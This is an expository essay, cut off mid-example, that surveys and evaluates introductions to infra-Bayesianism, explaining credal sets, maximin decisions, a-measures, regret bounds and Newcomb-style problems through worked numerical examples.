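# Introductions to infra-Bayesianism: what they explain, how accurately, and what they leave out

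## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what must an introduction to it get right?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework for agents that have to learn and decide when no hypothesis they can hold describes the world completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began setting it out in August 2020 in a series of long technical forum posts. Their motivation was AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them, and Kosoy in particular wanted theorems about how a learning agent will behave. Most such theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, an assumption infra-Bayesianism drops. It draws on imprecise probability, an older field that uses ranges of probabilities where ordinary theory uses a single number. Kosoy and Appel combined this with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that act, observe what follows and adjust.

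### The Bayesian agent and the missing world

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment. In the ordinary theory, each hypothesis is a full probability distribution, which assigns a probability to everything that could happen. The agent also has a prior, a set of weights that add up to 1 and express how much credence it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 again. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over hypotheses by their current weights.

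An example with two bits shows how this goes wrong. The four possible worlds are A (0, 0), B (0, 1), C (1, 0) and D (1, 1). Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of A, B and C, and zero to D. It then sees that the first bit is 1, which rules out A and B. D stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies its prior probability, so C gets probability 1 and the agent becomes certain that the second bit is 0. If the true world is D, the agent is wrong. Offered a choice between a sure utility of 0.99 and a gamble that gives 1 if the second bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, it takes the gamble and gets nothing. Seeing the second bit afterwards doesn't correct the agent's beliefs, because Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero.

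Learning theorists call this non-realizability, meaning that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. A very small weight on D would have prevented the problem. With 0.33 on each of A, B and C and 0.01 on D, the first bit leaves D at about 0.03, and the second rules out every hypothesis but D. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy cites the general result, the merging-of-opinions theorem. The agent's predictions converge to what actually happens if the prior gives the true environment some weight, but the theorem doesn't apply if the prior gives it none.

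A wrong set of hypotheses can do little harm or lasting harm, depending on the environment. Suppose an agent predicts coin flips on the assumption that they are independent with a fixed, unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over biases. Its forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession, so after k heads in n flips it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but gets the long-run frequency right. If the coin instead produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, those first fifteen flips contain ten tails and five heads. The agent then gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, just before sixteen heads in a row. At the end of every run it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side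 that is about to stop coming up, and it stays wrong for longer each time, however much data it has seen.

With only four possible worlds, an agent can and should give each one some weight. Kosoy argues that this fails for larger worlds because an agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must require less computation than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent and much else. Every hypothesis the agent can use therefore assumes that the world is computationally simple, and the agent gives that assumption probability 1. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief".

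Kosoy also argues from self-reference that an agent cannot hold a perfect prediction of itself, since it might read the prediction and do the opposite. Informal accounts of this argument are often not careful enough. A program can contain a compressed description of its own code, so being part of the world does not by itself rule out a self-model. The argument from computation seems safer to rely on.

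The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself fall outside H, and a player who adopts it makes the other player's assumption false. The standard remedy in learning theory is an agnostic guarantee, which says that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given list, whatever the environment is. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are hard to obtain beyond supervised learning, where the learner only has to label examples correctly. Infra-Bayesianism instead keeps the assumption that some hypothesis is true, but allows a true hypothesis to describe the environment incompletely.

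### Hypotheses that leave something open

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. Suppose an agent in the two-bit world knows that the first bit is 1 and has no idea about the second. A Bayesian would probably split the credence evenly between C and D. This is a definite opinion, even though it looks neutral, and the agent will bet on it. It values a ticket that pays 1 if the second bit is 1 at exactly 0.5. An infra-Bayesian instead holds the whole set of distributions that give zero probability to A and B and divide the probability between C and D in any proportion. This set includes world D, which the first agent had excluded.

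These sets are called credal sets, which Kosoy and Pathak define as nonempty, closed, convex sets of probability distributions. Closed means that the set contains its limit points, so a worst member exists. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every mixture of them. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 that Kosoy gives Filan as an example. With more outcomes, it is a solid shape in the space of distributions. The name goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley later built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets.

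Filan asks, as a Bayesian reader probably would, why we can't just put a probability distribution over the members of the set. Kosoy replies that averaging the members collapses them into one distribution, which again makes a prediction about everything. In the coin example, an agent that averages evenly over all possible biases gets Laplace's rule, which fails on the doubling runs. A credal set containing every distribution over sequences of flips also includes the doubling runs, and the agent never has to forecast them.

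Kosoy's example is an infinite string of bits and the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. The matching credal set consists of all distributions that give this property probability 1, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern that no computer could produce. An agent can learn and use the regular half of such a world without assuming it understands the other half. The transcript swaps odd and even partway through the example, which may confuse a newcomer but doesn't change the idea.

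It still has to act, and a set of distributions gives a set of expected utilities where a single distribution gave one number. Infra-Bayesianism takes the smallest. The lower expectation of an option is the least expected utility that any member of the credal set gives it, and the maximin rule is to choose the policy whose lower expectation is highest. A policy here is the agent's complete plan: for every history of actions and observations, it fixes what the agent does next. Writing K(π) for the set of distributions that are possible under policy π, and U for utility, the rule is

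maximize over π: min { E_P[U] : P in K(π) }.

Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent has no view about where in that range it lies. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains has an expected utility between 0.3 and 0.7, so its lower expectation is 0.3. A ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry also has a lower expectation of 0.3, because the probability of rain could be as high as 0.7. At even odds each ticket costs 0.5. An agent that maximizes lower expectation and has 0.5 in hand does better to keep the money, so it may decline both sides of the bet. A Bayesian never strictly prefers to decline both, because under any single probability of rain at least one of the tickets is worth 0.5 or more.

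Introductions can easily blur several other points in this example. The two lower expectations add up to 0.6, but owning both tickets pays exactly 1 in any weather, so lower expectations do not add up the way ordinary expectations do. The range also works like a gap between buying and selling prices. The agent will buy the rain ticket for less than 0.3 and will promise someone else a payment of 1 on rain for more than 0.7, but will do neither at prices in between. If the weather cannot depend on the toss, tossing a fair coin to decide which ticket to buy has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the chance of rain, which is as good as keeping the money. The minimum is taken over distributions, not single outcomes, so the rain ticket has a lower expectation of 0.3 even though its worst outcome is 0.

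Writers on the subject often imagine an adversary, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst member of the set. This picture is mathematically sound. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) treats a simple learning problem of this kind as a zero-sum game, in which the agent picks an option and an adversary picks a distribution from those attached to it. But the theory doesn't require the world to be hostile. If the true chance of rain is 0.6, a rain ticket pays 0.6 on average, and the 0.3 was only a lower bound.

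Kosoy and Pathak mention that the rule of maximizing the floor can be derived from natural axioms about preferences. The more practical reason to use the floor is that the agent's expected utility cannot fall below it if the true distribution is in the set. Someone who cares less about that guarantee than about doing well on average, by some rough guess, has less reason to accept maximin, and the axioms alone may not persuade them.

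### What a learning agent adds

The discussion so far has covered a single hypothesis, and an agent with only one would be too cautious. Kosoy tells Filan explicitly that the agent has many hypotheses, each a convex set, and a prior over them as a Bayesian would have. Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.7, another puts it between 0.8 and 0.9, and the agent gives each half its credence. The rain ticket is worth 0.3 under the first and 0.8 under the second, which averages to 0.55, so the agent now buys it at 0.5. If the agent had instead combined both ranges into one set from 0.3 to 0.9, it would have valued the ticket at 0.3 and declined to buy it.

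Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implement this distinction in a working program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A classical mixture averages hypotheses by their weights, while a Knightian mixture pools them without weights and takes the worst. If an introduction mentions only "the worst case", readers can't tell which mixture is meant. In the rain example, whether the agent buys depends on which one it uses.

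Credal sets are also not expressive enough for an agent that updates as it learns. Kosoy explains the problem in terms of hedging. A maximin plan made in advance often accepts a slightly worse result in one possible future to avoid a bad result in another. Once the agent learns which future it is in, updating each distribution separately discards the other future, and with it the reason for the hedge. The agent may then abandon a plan that it judged best at the start. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that the plan that looked best at the start still look best after each observation.

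Kosoy and Appel's repair is to give each probability distribution two extra numbers, a scale factor that multiplies it and a constant offset that records utility from branches that observation has ruled out. The result is called an a-measure. Aryal and colleagues write it as a pair (λμ, b), and the value it gives to a payoff f is λ·E_μ[f] + b. For instance, with a scale of 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.6 and an offset of 0.2, the value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures (formally, of slightly more general objects) that meets conditions such as closure, convexity and normalization. Its lower expectation is again the smallest value that any member gives. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematical encyclopedia, describes infradistributions as generalizing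 credal sets, and credal sets as generalizing probability distributions.

An introduction can reasonably begin with credal sets alone. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part course, does this to keep the mathematics simpler and goes beyond them only in its last part. Readers can see this from the contents page, so they need not conclude that credal sets are the whole theory.

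The framework has attracted people interested in decision theory partly because of the offset and partly because of how it treats problems in which something predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the best known of these, a predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of the agent's choice. Early in the interview with Filan, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as solving all such paradoxes, then in the same answer narrows this to a very large class of them. The condition, called pseudocausality, is that what happens must not depend on what the policy would do in situations that have probability zero. It comes up only later in the interview, so a reader who stopped after the first few minutes would miss it. Gelb's final part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, turns this into a theorem and also works through a version of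 Newcomb's problem that breaks the condition, where the framework does not recommend the best policy.

Learning theorists judge an agent by its regret, which is how much worse its policy does than the best policy for a given hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis says that lever one pays 1 with a probability that may vary between 0.3 and 0.7 from round to round, and lever two pays 1 with probability 0.4. The best guaranteed rate is 0.4 a round, from lever two, so the benchmark over 100 rounds is 40, and an agent that expects to collect 37 while learning this has a regret of 3. If lever one in fact pays at a rate of 0.6 throughout, someone who knew this would expect 60, but an agent that always pulls lever two still has zero regret, because its expected 40 matches the benchmark.

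Kosoy and Pathak define regret in this way, against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. They note that many related theories instead compare the learner with the best action for the actual environment or with the best fixed action in hindsight. Their benchmark is, as they say, easier to meet than the best hypothesis in hindsight. How much reward a low regret guarantees therefore depends on how narrow the hypotheses are. If the agent's class is learnable and also contains the narrower hypothesis that lever one pays between 0.55 and 0.65, the benchmark for that hypothesis is 55 over the same 100 rounds, and lever two is no longer good enough.

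Some texts, including those of Kosoy and Pathak and of Aryal and colleagues, maximize utility or reward, while others, including Gelb's, minimize loss. This difference causes needless confusion. When utility is replaced by loss, the smallest expected utility becomes the largest expected loss, and maximin becomes minimax. If loss is defined as 1 minus utility, the rain ticket has a worst expected loss of 0.7 and keeping the money has a loss of 0.5, so the agent still keeps the money. From here on, utilities run from 0 to 1, with higher being better, unless stated otherwise.

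### Five tests for an introduction

1. It should place the worst case inside a hypothesis and make clear that the agent still learns which hypotheses hold.
2. It should tell the reader that the full theory uses a-measures as well as probabilities, even if it teaches only credal sets.
3. Its account of updating should keep track of the value on branches that observation has ruled out.
4. It should give the conditions under which the results on Newcomb's problem and its relatives hold.
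5. It should present the guarantees as bounds on regret relative to a hypothesis, which may fall well short of the best that the actual environment allows.

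## How do the framework's authors explain it, and who has tried since?

Most introductions to infra-Bayesianism are posts on LessWrong, the forum where Kosoy and Appel publish, and its index of posts on the subject gives dates for nearly all of them. The first was Kosoy and Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel wrote up under the name Diffractor. Kosoy then explained the framework in two interviews on AXRP, Filan's podcast. Adam Shimi, Thomas Larsen and David Matolcsi have each written introductions. So have Jan, a blogger, in *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), and two pseudonymous forum members, Lorxus in *Untangling Infrabayesianism* (2023) and CarolusRenniusVitellius in *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023). There are also an exercise sheet and a video series. The most recent introductions are Gelb's course and the program by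 Aryal and colleagues.

| Date | Author | Form | Mathematics assumed | Ideas covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2020 | Kosoy and Appel | Forum post that opens a technical series | Probability, some measure theory | Non-realizability, worst case, updating, predictors |
| Jan 2021 | Shimi | Long forum post | Linear algebra, some measure theory | Related research, infradistributions over finitely many outcomes, predictors |
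| Mar 2021 | Kosoy, on AXRP | Podcast, episode 5 | Basic probability | Credal sets, learning, predictors and where the method fails |
| Apr 2022 | Kosoy, on AXRP | Podcast, episode 14 | Basic probability, later some computability | What is new, infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| May 2022 | Jan | Blog post | High-school mathematics | Updating, with a lost phone as the example |
| May 2022 | Larsen | Forum post | Basic probability, set notation | Non-realizability, credal sets, maximin, Newcomb's problem |
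| Sept 2022 | Appel and others | Exercise sheet | University mathematics | Rebuilding the theory through proofs |
| Sept 2022 | Joint authors | Video series | Aimed at beginners | Basics of the theory |
| Feb 2023 | Matolcsi | Critical review and companion post | Learning theory | Performance guarantees, criticisms |
| Apr 2023 | Matolcsi | Non-technical forum post | None | The basic ideas |
| Aug 2023 | Lorxus | PDF of about 12,000 words | University mathematics | A second rewriting of the theory |
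| Sept 2023 | CarolusRenniusVitellius | Summary with exercises | High-school probability | Doing the calculations |
| May–Dec 2025 | Gelb | Five-part course | University analysis and probability | Credal sets, regret, decision processes, predictors |
| May 2026 | Aryal and colleagues | Program with a paper | Probability, reinforcement learning | Two kinds of mixture, a-measures, robustness |

Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend the first text in the table to beginners. In a note they added later, they call its notation obsolete, admit that the text is not designed for teaching, and send readers to Gelb instead. The text is still the best record of what they thought needed explaining.

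### The 2020 introduction

Kosoy and Appel start by noting that few guarantees exist for agents that act when none of their hypotheses is true. Even for Bayesian prediction, the best result they could find, by Shalizi, assumes an ergodic environment, roughly one that settles into a stable long-run pattern. Kosoy later tells Filan that this isn't much help because the real world will only settle down that way at the heat death of the universe.

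They propose settling for properties of the environment that are easy to compute, and they set three requirements. Updating must agree with the plan made at the start. Two hypotheses must count as one if they never differ in any way that matters. The framework must also handle environments that respond to the agent's whole policy as well as its actions.

The requirement about equivalent hypotheses changes what a hypothesis is. Suppose an agent can go left or right and will then win or lose. One hypothesis contains two environments, one where left wins and right loses, and one where right wins and left loses. Another hypothesis contains an environment where the agent always wins and one where it always loses. The two lists have no environment in common, but under either hypothesis the agent may win or lose whichever way it goes. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace the list of environments with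 a function that maps each policy to the set of distributions it might lead to. They call this a belief function, and it plays the role of K(π) in the maximin rule.

The example works only if the agent doesn't randomize. By tossing a fair coin, it could guarantee a 0.5 chance of winning under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second. Kosoy and Appel deliberately consider only policies that don't randomize. To toss a coin, an agent has to find one in its environment, and that coin may not be reliable. Kosoy and Appel mention a nanobot too small to carry a good random number generator, and a generator that becomes biased in strong magnetic fields.

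This also affects the rain-ticket example, where tossing a fair coin to choose a ticket was worth 0.5 because the weather could not depend on the toss. Suppose instead that the chance of rain can be 0.3 when the coin picks the rain ticket and 0.7 when it picks the dry one. Whichever ticket the coin picks then pays with probability 0.3, so tossing is worth only 0.3, no better than buying either ticket outright.

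To deal with predictors, Kosoy and Appel let Murphy choose among environments, each with a fixed prediction built in, and give the agent a very high or infinite reward if its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so it always picks a correct prediction. They call this the Nirvana trick and say straight away that it needs repairs before it works.

Of the five tests for an introduction, the post does best on the two about harder parts of the theory. Kosoy and Appel explain that sets of probability distributions are not enough, and they use a small coin game to show why an update must keep the utility from the branch that did not happen. They are less clear about learning. They mention a prior over several hypotheses only in a preview of later posts, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent has one big set and always assumes the worst case in it. They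 warn that one version of the trick for handling predictors covers fewer problems than the other, and they mention pseudocausal hypotheses without defining them. They correctly describe the guarantees as lower bounds on expected utility, but they don't introduce regret.

### What Filan's questions drew out

Many of the examples in the first interview, from March 2021, have come up already. The interview is useful as an explanation mainly because Kosoy, in answering Filan's questions, spelled out things that are hard to find in the posts.

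Filan sums up the framework as addressing two separate problems: coping with worlds that no hypothesis describes, and choosing well when something predicts the agent. Kosoy answers that the second is a special case of the first. If the environment contains something that can predict the agent, the agent cannot also predict it, so the agent has no complete hypothesis about that environment. The 2020 post presents the two topics side by side, and a newcomer may wonder what a theory of incomplete hypotheses has to do with Newcomb's problem.

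Filan also asks whether the agent is basically a Bayesian over its hypotheses, with the worst case applying only inside each one. Kosoy replies "Sort of" and gives two equivalent descriptions. They agree in the earlier example, which had two equally weighted ranges for the chance of rain, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9. The first averages the worst cases of the two ranges, which gave the rain ticket a value of 0.55. The second averages every possible pair of numbers, one from each range. This produces a single range from (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55 to (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8, whose worst case is again 0.55.

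Near the end, Filan asks, half jokingly, whether someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism in middle age should apply the worst-case rule from birth or from the day they converted. Kosoy hadn't thought about it, but suggests choosing the policy that is best from the beginning, with the earlier choices taken as given. This leads her to say that an infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done if things had gone differently, neither of which affects an update by Bayes' rule. A reader of the 2020 post has to work out this dependence from the coin game.

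Filan also raises a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which prompts Kosoy to state the pseudocausality condition. The interview covers learning, the extra numbers in an a-measure, the branch not taken and the limits on the Newcomb results. Kosoy also mentions regret bounds as work in progress, with results for some toy settings, but doesn't explain what an agent's performance is measured against.

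Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that this episode finally let him understand the sequence well enough to summarize it. That is good evidence the interview helps, but Shah regularly read technical work of this kind, and a beginner might get less from it.

Shah's summary explains updating in more detail than the interview does. Suppose distributions A and B are in the same set, the agent observes something to which A gave probability 0.5 and B gave 0.01, and the agent can expect a utility of 0.8 from here on under either distribution. Multiplying each distribution by the probability it gave to the observation, which seems a sensible way to favour A, gives values of 0.4 for A and 0.008 for B. A worst-case rule uses the lower value, so the agent would choose according to B even though the evidence counts against it.

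Adding back the utility from the branch that did not happen can fix this. If the agent would have got 0.6 there under A and 0.9 under B, the totals are:

- A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7
- B: 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.899

A is now the worst case, as it should be.

Shah was less sure about the worst-case rule, and suspected that other rules might work as well. Kosoy replied that the worst-case rule is what guarantees the agent a level of utility. She also corrected Shah's account of what was new, pointing out that decision theorists had long used Knightian uncertainty.

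### What Kosoy claims as new

Kosoy gave a fuller answer on this point in AXRP's episode 14, from April 2022. The decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule. They used orderings over policies, whereas Kosoy and Appel use sets of a-measures, or equivalently a certain kind of function that assigns a value to every payoff. Kosoy's other two claims of novelty are the combination with reinforcement learning, including regret bounds, and the application to Newcomb's problem and related problems. Introductions that present worst-case reasoning over a set as the invention therefore credit Kosoy and Appel with the wrong contribution.

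Filan asks again what the agent would lose by averaging over the set, and Kosoy makes a stronger claim than before. She says a Bayesian agent will fail to learn the even bits too, however regular they are, if nothing in its prior matches how the odd bits behave.

This is not true in general. Suppose every hypothesis treats the odd bits as fair coin flips independent of the even bits. Then any sequence of odd bits multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the same factor, so the odd bits don't affect how well the agent learns about the even bits.

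Problems arise when the hypotheses link forecasts for the even bits to forecasts for the odd bits. Suppose one hypothesis makes every bit a fair flip, while another gives a 1 with probability 0.6 on even bits and 1/3 on odd bits. In the actual sequence, half of the even bits and a third of the odd bits are 1, so each hypothesis is right about one half of the sequence. After 150 bits of each kind, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by about 230 to 1. The odd bits have made the agent confident in the wrong forecast for the even bits. A hypothesis that covered only the even bits, treating them as fair flips, would have stayed true throughout.

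Most of the episode is about infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension in which hypotheses describe the world from the outside and the agent has to find itself in it. To show why this might be needed, Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. A physicist would immediately dismiss the idea that physics changes whenever all the pixels go black, but for an agent that describes everything through its own inputs, that idea is only slightly more complicated than the idea that physics stays the same.

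Later, Kosoy describes some preliminary work on quantum mechanics, in which a hypothesis fixes the probabilities for each measurement but leaves the correlations between measurements open. In a simpler version with two coins, an agent knows that each coin is fair but knows nothing about how they are linked. The probability of two heads can then be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the probability that the coins match can be anything from 0 to 1.

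The episode is a poor place to start and makes more sense to someone who has already heard the first interview. Kosoy distinguishes credal sets from general infradistributions and mentions regret bounds, but the opening recap doesn't explain how an update accounts for the branch not taken, and it omits the conditions on the Newcomb results. A prior over convex sets comes up only later, as part of physicalism.

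### Can an agent contain its own world?

The case for incomplete hypotheses depends on the claim that an agent cannot have a complete one, and the introductions give two arguments for this claim. In the 2020 introduction, Kosoy and Appel argue that the world takes more computation than any hypothesis the agent can use.

This argument holds however short the true hypothesis is. Suppose an agent can perform a million operations a second, and simulating one second of its world takes a billion. Even if the agent had the exact laws of that world written on a single page, it would need 1,000 seconds to work out what happens in the next second, and by then the answer would be useless.

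Larsen begins with a different argument. An agent that is part of its environment would have to model itself in every detail. The model would be at least as big as the agent and would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end.

A commenter under Larsen's post objected that the argument, stated this informally, is more naturally false than true. Programmers have long known how to write a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine stores a description of the rest of the program and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as text to print. The commenter proposed building a world model in a similar way, by leaving a hole in the description where the agent's own model belongs, compressing everything else, and putting the compressed result in the hole.

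The commenter accepts that compression has a limit. If the agent makes up 10 bits of a 30-bit world, the other 20 bits can be arranged in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. The agent has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so it cannot have a different state for each arrangement. It can still describe up to 1,024 of them exactly, which may be enough if the likely worlds are the regular ones.

Kosoy herself relies on quines in episode 14. A physicalist agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own source code, and she remarks that a program can always get its own code by quining. This is compatible with her statement in the first interview that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, if a perfect model means one that predicts what the agent will do. An agent that has its own code doesn't yet have the output. If it tries to decide by first running a complete copy of itself, the copy must run another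 copy, and so on, so it never decides. Having the code also doesn't help in Kosoy's other case, where an agent reads a prediction of what it will do and does the opposite.

The argument from self-models, then, establishes only a limit on self-prediction. The argument from computation is broader, because it also applies to an agent outside its environment. Larsen uses it too, giving the example of a Minecraft player, who is not part of the game but still cannot hold a probability distribution over everything in it. Kosoy made the same point in reply to Shah, adding that the environment might contain other agents as complex as the agent itself.

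Even this argument doesn't show that a Bayesian agent will do badly. Some of its predictions will be wrong or missing, but that may hurt its performance only a little, as with the alternating coin, or a lot, as with the doubling runs.

### A job explaining infra-Bayesianism

By early 2022 the theory had a reputation for being unreadable. On 23 March the alignment researcher Abram Demski advertised for someone to help communicate it (Abram 2022, *Job Offering*). He had talked to several people who gave up on the existing posts, and suspected that nearly everyone did. He had carefully worked through the first three more than once himself and still didn't feel confident using the ideas in his own work. Applicants had to be good editors and able to fully understand the mathematics (topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis). The next day Rogers (2022, *Infrabayesianism*)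 shared the advertisement on a chat server for category theorists.

Demski thought the effort worthwhile because infra-Bayesianism can limit how bad an agent's decisions are. Logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, also copes with non-realizability, but its guarantees limit how wrong the agent's predictions are, which he considered much less relevant to safety.

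Some of the comments under the advertisement show how little readers had understood. One person guessed that the idea might be to put Bayesian agents inside a larger Bayesian model. Another asked whether a beta distribution, a standard way of spreading credence over the possible biases of a coin, is an infradistribution because it covers many distributions. But a beta distribution gives each of them a weight, so they average out to a single distribution, whereas a credal set over the same biases has no weights.

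A commenter in the same thread, whose name is missing from the stored copy, gives one of the best short explanations of the theory. The commenter describes an infradistribution as mostly a generalization of sets of probability distributions that has a good update rule. If the true environment lies inside one of the agent's imprecise hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable, the agent eventually does as well as one that had assumed that hypothesis from the start. The hypothesis should not include too many other possibilities, or the guarantee will be weak. This is a plain-language account of regret, which is missing from both the 2020 post and the first interview. The explanation is weaker on updating. The commenter says you can't just update every distribution in the set, for "reasons i am forgetting".

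One of the framework's authors replied that the missing reason is dynamic consistency, and that Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper with the correct rule dates from 1993. The author also questioned the commenter's claim that the guarantees needed the new update rule. Good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice, the author wrote, and work on those had only just begun. It was not yet clear whether the theory needed fully general infradistributions, credal sets, or something narrower still.

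Other commenters asked for a wiki, a list of frequently asked questions, a recorded talk, or a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages pitched between the podcast and the full sequence. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and was told "Yes", but not given a name. Appel was also working on a textbook. In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory.

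## Is it only a game against an adversary?

Wentworth suspected that infra-Bayesianism was ordinary game theory in unfamiliar notation. In *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023), where he announced his prize, he guessed that the agent wants guarantees that hold in the worst case, so it models its environment as containing an adversary who sets everything the agent wants guarantees about to the worst possible value. This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists have studied such games for about a century, and Wentworth complained that Kosoy and Appel were rederiving parts of that work in the language of measure theory without mentioning it.

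If he is right, newcomers could skip much of the mathematics and start from a subject that many of them already know.

### The contest

Wentworth included a short sample of what he wanted. In the maximin rule, he wrote, the agent maximizes and the adversary minimizes. The adversary's strategy determines which environment the agent faces. The adversary can also choose between strategies at random, so the agent can face any mixture of those environments, which is why the set of environments is convex.

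Wentworth asked for a post that covered as many of the theory's main definitions and results as possible in this style, without the measure theory. An explanation of where the theory differs from a zero-sum game could also win. The deadline was the end of April, and he would judge the entries himself. He counted his own sample as an entry, so he would pay no one unless someone improved on it.

Readers pledged another $980 in the comments, which brought the pool to $1,480. Someone who had looked closely at the theory then told one backer that it might not be very insightful, and the backer began to expect that it would reduce to game theory. Another commenter remembered Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result about the equivalence. This account is second-hand, but it fits what she has published.

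On 9 May Wentworth announced that no entry had done exactly what he asked. He gave 75% of the pool, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a non-technical explanation posted two weeks earlier. Matolcsi had studied the theory on a research scholarship. Wentworth thought his piece was the best conceptual explanation so far and the only introduction he had seen that framed the theory substantially differently from the original. His main reservation was that it used no mathematics, so a reader still couldn't match the ideas to the formulas.

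### Murphy and the laws

Matolcsi's agent assumes that a malevolent deity, Murphy, controls its environment. Murphy knows the agent's full policy from the beginning and wants to maximize its lifetime loss. But Murphy must obey some law, and the agent doesn't know which. Each of the agent's hypotheses is therefore a candidate law, which describes what Murphy can and cannot do.

The two levers from the earlier regret example fit this description. Under the law in that example ("law" is Matolcsi's word for a hypothesis), lever two must pay with probability 0.4, and Murphy may choose any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever one, afresh in each round. Murphy chooses only the probability, and chance decides whether the lever pays. Such a law attaches a credal set to each action, and the members of that set are Murphy's permitted choices.

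Murphy also plans ahead and may hold back for a while if this misleads the agent, as Matolcsi points out in a longer companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). Suppose an agent has 10,000 rounds, tries each lever 100 times, and then keeps pulling whichever paid more often. Murphy can let lever one pay with probability 0.7 during the trial and 0.3 afterwards. The agent will almost certainly settle on lever one and collect about 3,050 in total, with 70 + 40 from the trial and 2,940 from the remaining rounds. It would have collected about 4,000 by pulling only lever two.

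Matolcsi's remedy is for the agent to keep comparing the average payoffs and to keep trying every lever occasionally, but less and less often. In this example, lever one's average falls to 0.4 after 400 pulls (100 at 0.7 and 300 at 0.3), and the agent then switches to lever two. By then lever one has yielded about 160, the same as 400 pulls of lever two would have, so the agent has lost nothing by being deceived.

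Calling this "learning the law" is slightly loose. If lever one pays at a rate of 0.6 throughout, the agent can't tell whether the law allows rates from 0.3 to 0.7 or only from 0.55 to 0.65. It only needs to do about as well as someone who knew the law could guarantee.

### Why the sets are convex

Matolcsi explains convexity differently from Wentworth. The convex hull of a set of distributions is the set together with all mixtures of its members. The worst member of the hull is as bad as the worst member of the original set, whatever the agent cares about, so we may as well assume that every law allows a convex set. Kosoy gives the same argument in her 2024 thesis.

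Suppose a law allows the chance of rain to be 0.3 or 0.7 and nothing in between. For any option, write E₁ for its expected utility when the chance is 0.3 and E₂ for its expected utility when the chance is 0.7. A mixture that puts weight q on the first distribution gives the option an expected utility of

q·E₁ + (1 − q)·E₂.

A mixture's expectation is a weighted average of the expectations under the two original distributions, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. Adding the mixtures therefore can't lower the minimum, and it can't raise it either, because the original distributions are still in the set. The rain ticket has a lower expectation of 0.3 with or without the mixtures, and every other option's lower expectation is also unchanged. An agent that chooses by lower expectation will therefore behave the same either way.

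Closing the set is harmless for a similar reason. If the chance of rain could be anything strictly above 0.3, adding 0.3 itself would not change the ticket's floor.

Wentworth's explanation leads to the same sets, but readers could conclude from it that the adversary benefits from mixing. An adversary who already knows the agent's policy gains nothing by mixing, because no mixture is worse for the agent than the worst single distribution. Mixing helps the adversary only if the agent can respond to the adversary's choice.

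### Who moves first, and who sees the coin?

Suppose an agent has to cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. It knows that one of them will be jammed and has no idea which. Its utilities are:

| | Tunnel jammed | Bridge jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the bridge | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Agent takes the tunnel | 0.3 | 0.7 |

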